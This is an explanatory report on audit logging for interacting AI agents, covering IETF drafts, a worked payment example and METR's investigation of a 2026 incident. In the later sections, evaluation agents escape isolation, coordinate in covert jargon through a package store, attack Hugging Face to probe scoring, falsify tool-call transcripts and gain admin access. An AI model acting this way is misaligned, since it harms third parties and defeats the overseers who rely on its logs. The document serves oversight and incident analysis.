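- **A receipt from a transparency log** proves that a record existed, with its present content, when someone registered it. Neither company can later deny it or replace it with another version.

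As with a hash chain, neither mechanism ensures that a record is true.

Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer an auditing service that is independent of the agent it records. They also allow a simpler arrangement in which each company runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the other over their existing connection. This requires more trust in each company, but both would still have a copy made before any dispute.

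The draft is less clear about who writes the action records. Its overview says the agent does, but a later part says they come from the point where the call took effect, which would usually be the service. Who writes them matters because a bank's record of a payment is much better evidence than the paying agent's own account. Kühlewind and Birkholz also accept that their design can't handle a service that refuses to keep records, or operators who all collude.

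In May they proposed an IETF working group called AUDIT. Brooks (2026) reproduces their draft charter in *Re*, a message to an IETF mailing list. Under the charter, the group would define data formats and protocol extensions but not auditing policies, so companies would still decide what to record and for how long. The September version of the architecture is still an individual draft with no formal standing.

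### Who signs and who holds the log

Three other individual drafts cover parts of the same problem. They differ mainly in who vouches for the record:

| Draft | What it records | Who signs | Who holds the log | State in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Intent, delegation, authorisation and actions | An auditing service, sometimes also the agent | Preferably an independent party | Version 01, valid until 11 March 2027 |
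| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | Messages, tool calls and reasoning | Whoever makes the record | Not fixed; works with outside transparency logs | Version 00 expired on 29 August; version 01 followed two days later |
| Agent Audit Trail | Actions, decisions and delegations, with contents as hashes | The agent, optionally | In practice, whoever runs the agent | Version 00 expired on 29 September |
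| AGTP-LOG | An agent's creation, suspension and revocation | The platform that issued the agent's identity | The same platform | Version 02, valid until 27 November |

In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) define a common format for recording whole conversations, including the model's reasoning where it is available. Their first goal is to ensure that the record matches the actual conversation. A signature alone can't ensure this, so they plan to combine the format with attestation and transparency logs. The full text would be the most useful evidence in a dispute about wording, but it is also the most sensitive.

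*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes a log that doesn't store the text of delegated tasks. When an agent delegates a task, it records the other agent's identifier, a hash of the task description and any constraints. The records form a hash chain, and the agent can sign them with its own key. An intruder who controls the agent could therefore sign false records. Each chain covers only one agent's session, and the delegation record has no field for the other agent's task identifier. An auditor could still match the two agents' records by the hash of the task description if both agents hashed the same text.

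In *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), the platform that issued an agent's identity signs every log entry, and nobody else, including the agent, can submit one. This prevents the agent from forging its history but leaves the platform in charge of both the entries and the log. Outside witnesses could expose a platform that shows different versions of the log to different people, but Hood leaves their exact role to a later version of the protocol. The log also contains no messages. The accounts department could use it to check whether the partner's agent was suspended on the day of a payment, but not what the agent did.

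Version 02 of AGTP-LOG also seems to contain a circular step. The platform must log a statement that includes the agent's identifier, but it computes that identifier from a document that already contains the log's receipt for the statement. Hood also incorrectly writes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires cryptographically verifiable provenance.

The accounts department shouldn't build its payment process around any of these formats yet, but it can adopt their main idea now by agreeing on a shared identifier with the partner and having both companies record it.

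### The payment request from both sides

Suppose the two companies have done this. The accounts agent puts the trace identifier pay-2091 in the metadata of its request. The task identifier alone wouldn't be enough, because the partner's server assigns it only after receiving the request. If the request got lost, there would be no task identifier to search for.

The two companies then hold these records, all with the identifier pay-2091:

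| Record | Kept by | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Company | 09:31:48 | J. Martin approves 8,420 euros to supplier 311 |
| A2 | Company | 09:32:05 | The partner's agent may pay invoice 2091 once, up to 8,420 euros, to a stated account, until 17:00 |
| A3 | Company | 09:32:07 | The accounts agent sends the request; hash of the message |
| B1 | Partner | 09:32:08 | The partner's agent receives the request and opens task 88f3; hash of the message, credential used |
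| B2 | Partner | 09:40:15 | The partner's agent instructs the bank; amount, account, bank reference |
| A4 | Company | 09:40:21 | The accounts agent receives the state "completed" for task 88f3 |

An auditor can match them in four steps:

1. **Collect the records.** The auditor asks both companies for everything marked pay-2091 and follows the references between events. A reference to a record that nobody has supplied reveals a gap.
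2. **Compare the messages.** The hashes in A3 and B1 should be identical. Both companies have to hash the message exactly as it was on the network, before any gateway reorders its fields.
3. **Compare the payment with the authority.** The amount, account and time in B2 have to fall within the limits in A2.
4. **Check an outside record.** The bank reference in B2 should appear on the company's bank statement with the same amount and account.

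Some disputes are then easy to settle, and others aren't:

| Dispute | Evidence | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| The partner paid the wrong amount | A3, B1 and the bank statement | Yes |
| The partner paid twice | Number of requests compared with number of payments | Yes |
| The partner says that it never received the request | Signed reply from the partner, or a receipt for B1 | Yes, if one exists |
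| The money went to a fraudster's account | A2 shows whether the company supplied the account | The source of the error, but not who bears the loss |
| J. Martin withdrew the approval just before the payment | Order of the cancellation and B2 | Only if the partner acknowledged the cancellation |
| The partner's agent waited eight minutes and the company missed a discount | None | No, unless the partner discloses its internal records |

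The third dispute is hard to settle because an encrypted connection lets the accounts agent verify that it is talking to the partner but leaves no proof that the agent could show to anyone else. Without a signature from the partner, A4 is only the company's record of the partner's reply. The card signature doesn't help, because it covers the partner's description of its agent and not the agent's replies. The companies should therefore sign payment requests and confirmations, or register hashes of these messages with a log that neither company controls.

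In the fifth dispute, a difference of a few seconds between the company's clock and the partner's could reverse the apparent order of events if J. Martin withdrew the approval at 09:40:10 by the company's clock. An acknowledgement settles the order if the partner also records it in its own log before B2, because the same clock then times both events.

### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

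The payment example assumes that both agents use the agreed channel. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents communicated through an unplanned channel.

OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store for software packages. They sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards.

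Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a third investigator from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI without payment from the company. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and the reasoning their models produced.

The board had no delegation records, but the investigators could often trace a message to the agents that wrote and read it. This allowed them to reconstruct a lot:

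- **How the group grew.** Within a few hours of the first message, over 50 agents had joined and sent more than 1,000 messages.
- **Who directed the work.** One agent issued roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.
- **How many joined the attack.** Of 533 agents that were already on the board, over 90% took part.
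- **Why they attacked.** The agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's automated scoring worked, more than to steal answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

The last finding depends heavily on the recorded reasoning. A log of tool calls would have shown the attack but probably not its purpose, which Hugging Face's own records could not have shown either.

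The investigators also found several gaps:

| Gap | What the investigators found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Other channels | Some agents exchanged files through outside services or other parts of the package store | How much they exchanged there, though probably a small share |
| Missing activity | Most transcripts lacked a small part, often because a reset had erased it | Slightly under 10% of the activity on the board |
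| False entries | Agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of transcripts, apparently as small tests | Whether subtler falsifications escaped notice |
| Times | The transcripts gave no times for individual actions | The exact order of some events, since METR had to estimate the times |
| Late copy | OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it | Whether they had deleted or edited any messages |

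The investigators estimated how complete their evidence was by choosing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. Other investigators could use this good check wherever they have two sources to compare. But a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points. If a tenth of the activity was missing from the transcripts, about 7,000 of the messages and files would have no matching action.

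The false entries are the most worrying problem for anyone who relies on an agent's log. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and a hash chain would have preserved the false entry. The investigators could spot such cases partly because the transcripts still showed the agents' preparations. They saw no sign of large-scale falsification but couldn't rule it out.

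OpenAI and Hugging Face took longer than they should have to match their records of the attack. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In such cases, investigators have to match credentials, network addresses and times, because an agent that breaks into another company's systems has no reason to attach a shared trace identifier. They can do this much faster if each agent has its own credentials.

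OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR and Redwood did not examine that claim. OpenAI also plans to monitor the models' reasoning.

### Channels nobody planned to log

Agents can communicate through any place where one can write and another can read. The package store was built to supply software, and its designers hadn't set out to keep users' activity separate. The accounts agent and the partner's agent could likewise exchange text through a shared folder, the comments on an invoice or the reference line of a bank transfer. None of these exchanges would appear in the A2A records.

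The department could list the places that both agents can reach and remove the accounts agent's write access where it isn't needed. The services themselves should log the remaining writes, since the agent's own log may be incomplete or false. An agent that is allowed to write a payment reference can still put a message in it, and the log will store the reference without marking it as a message. Restricting the reference to an invoice number would leave much less room for a message.

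### Messages whose meaning is unclear

Messages between agents can be hard to understand even when auditors have them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident packed names, software versions and requests into long strings of capitals and abbreviations. They also gave ordinary words special meanings. "Poisoned" described an agent that had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and so treated disqualification by the scorer as a risk. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on their third visit that it was usually an agent's name.

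The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators. The broad findings are probably sound, since they rest on many transcripts, but individual anecdotes deserve more caution.

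Companies can prevent much of this trouble in routine transactions if the partner accepts payment instructions only in fixed fields for the invoice, amount, currency and account. The partner's harness should ignore free text when it sets the payment. If the accounts agent can write "settle 2091 as usual", the two companies may later disagree about what was usual, and a perfect record of the message won't resolve the dispute.

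### Confidentiality between companies

Linked records can give a partner more information than it needs. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the shared context reveals how large a job is, which people and agents took part, and how they divided the work. From a few months of payment requests, the partner could learn who approves large invoices and which other suppliers' agents the company uses.

They suggest several remedies. The company can replace the list of participants with a meaningless code before a request leaves its systems, and keep the key to that code in its own audit store. It can use a different identifier for each partner, so that partners can't combine their logs. It can also register only the hash of a message and keep the text private. Even then, the receipt reveals that an interaction took place and when.

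These measures hide information from both the partner and any auditor, who then needs the company's cooperation to decode the records. An independent auditor with access to both companies' records could compare them without showing either company the other's files.

The Hugging Face investigation is an example of such an arrangement. OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR states that, except where the report says so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they have more basis for judging the findings than if OpenAI had investigated alone.

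The accounts department and its partner should settle these terms in their contract before a dispute arises, while neither knows whose records will be embarrassing. The contract should name the auditor, set a deadline for producing records and require both companies to keep them for the same period. If the periods differ, the partner could lawfully delete its records while the department still has its own.
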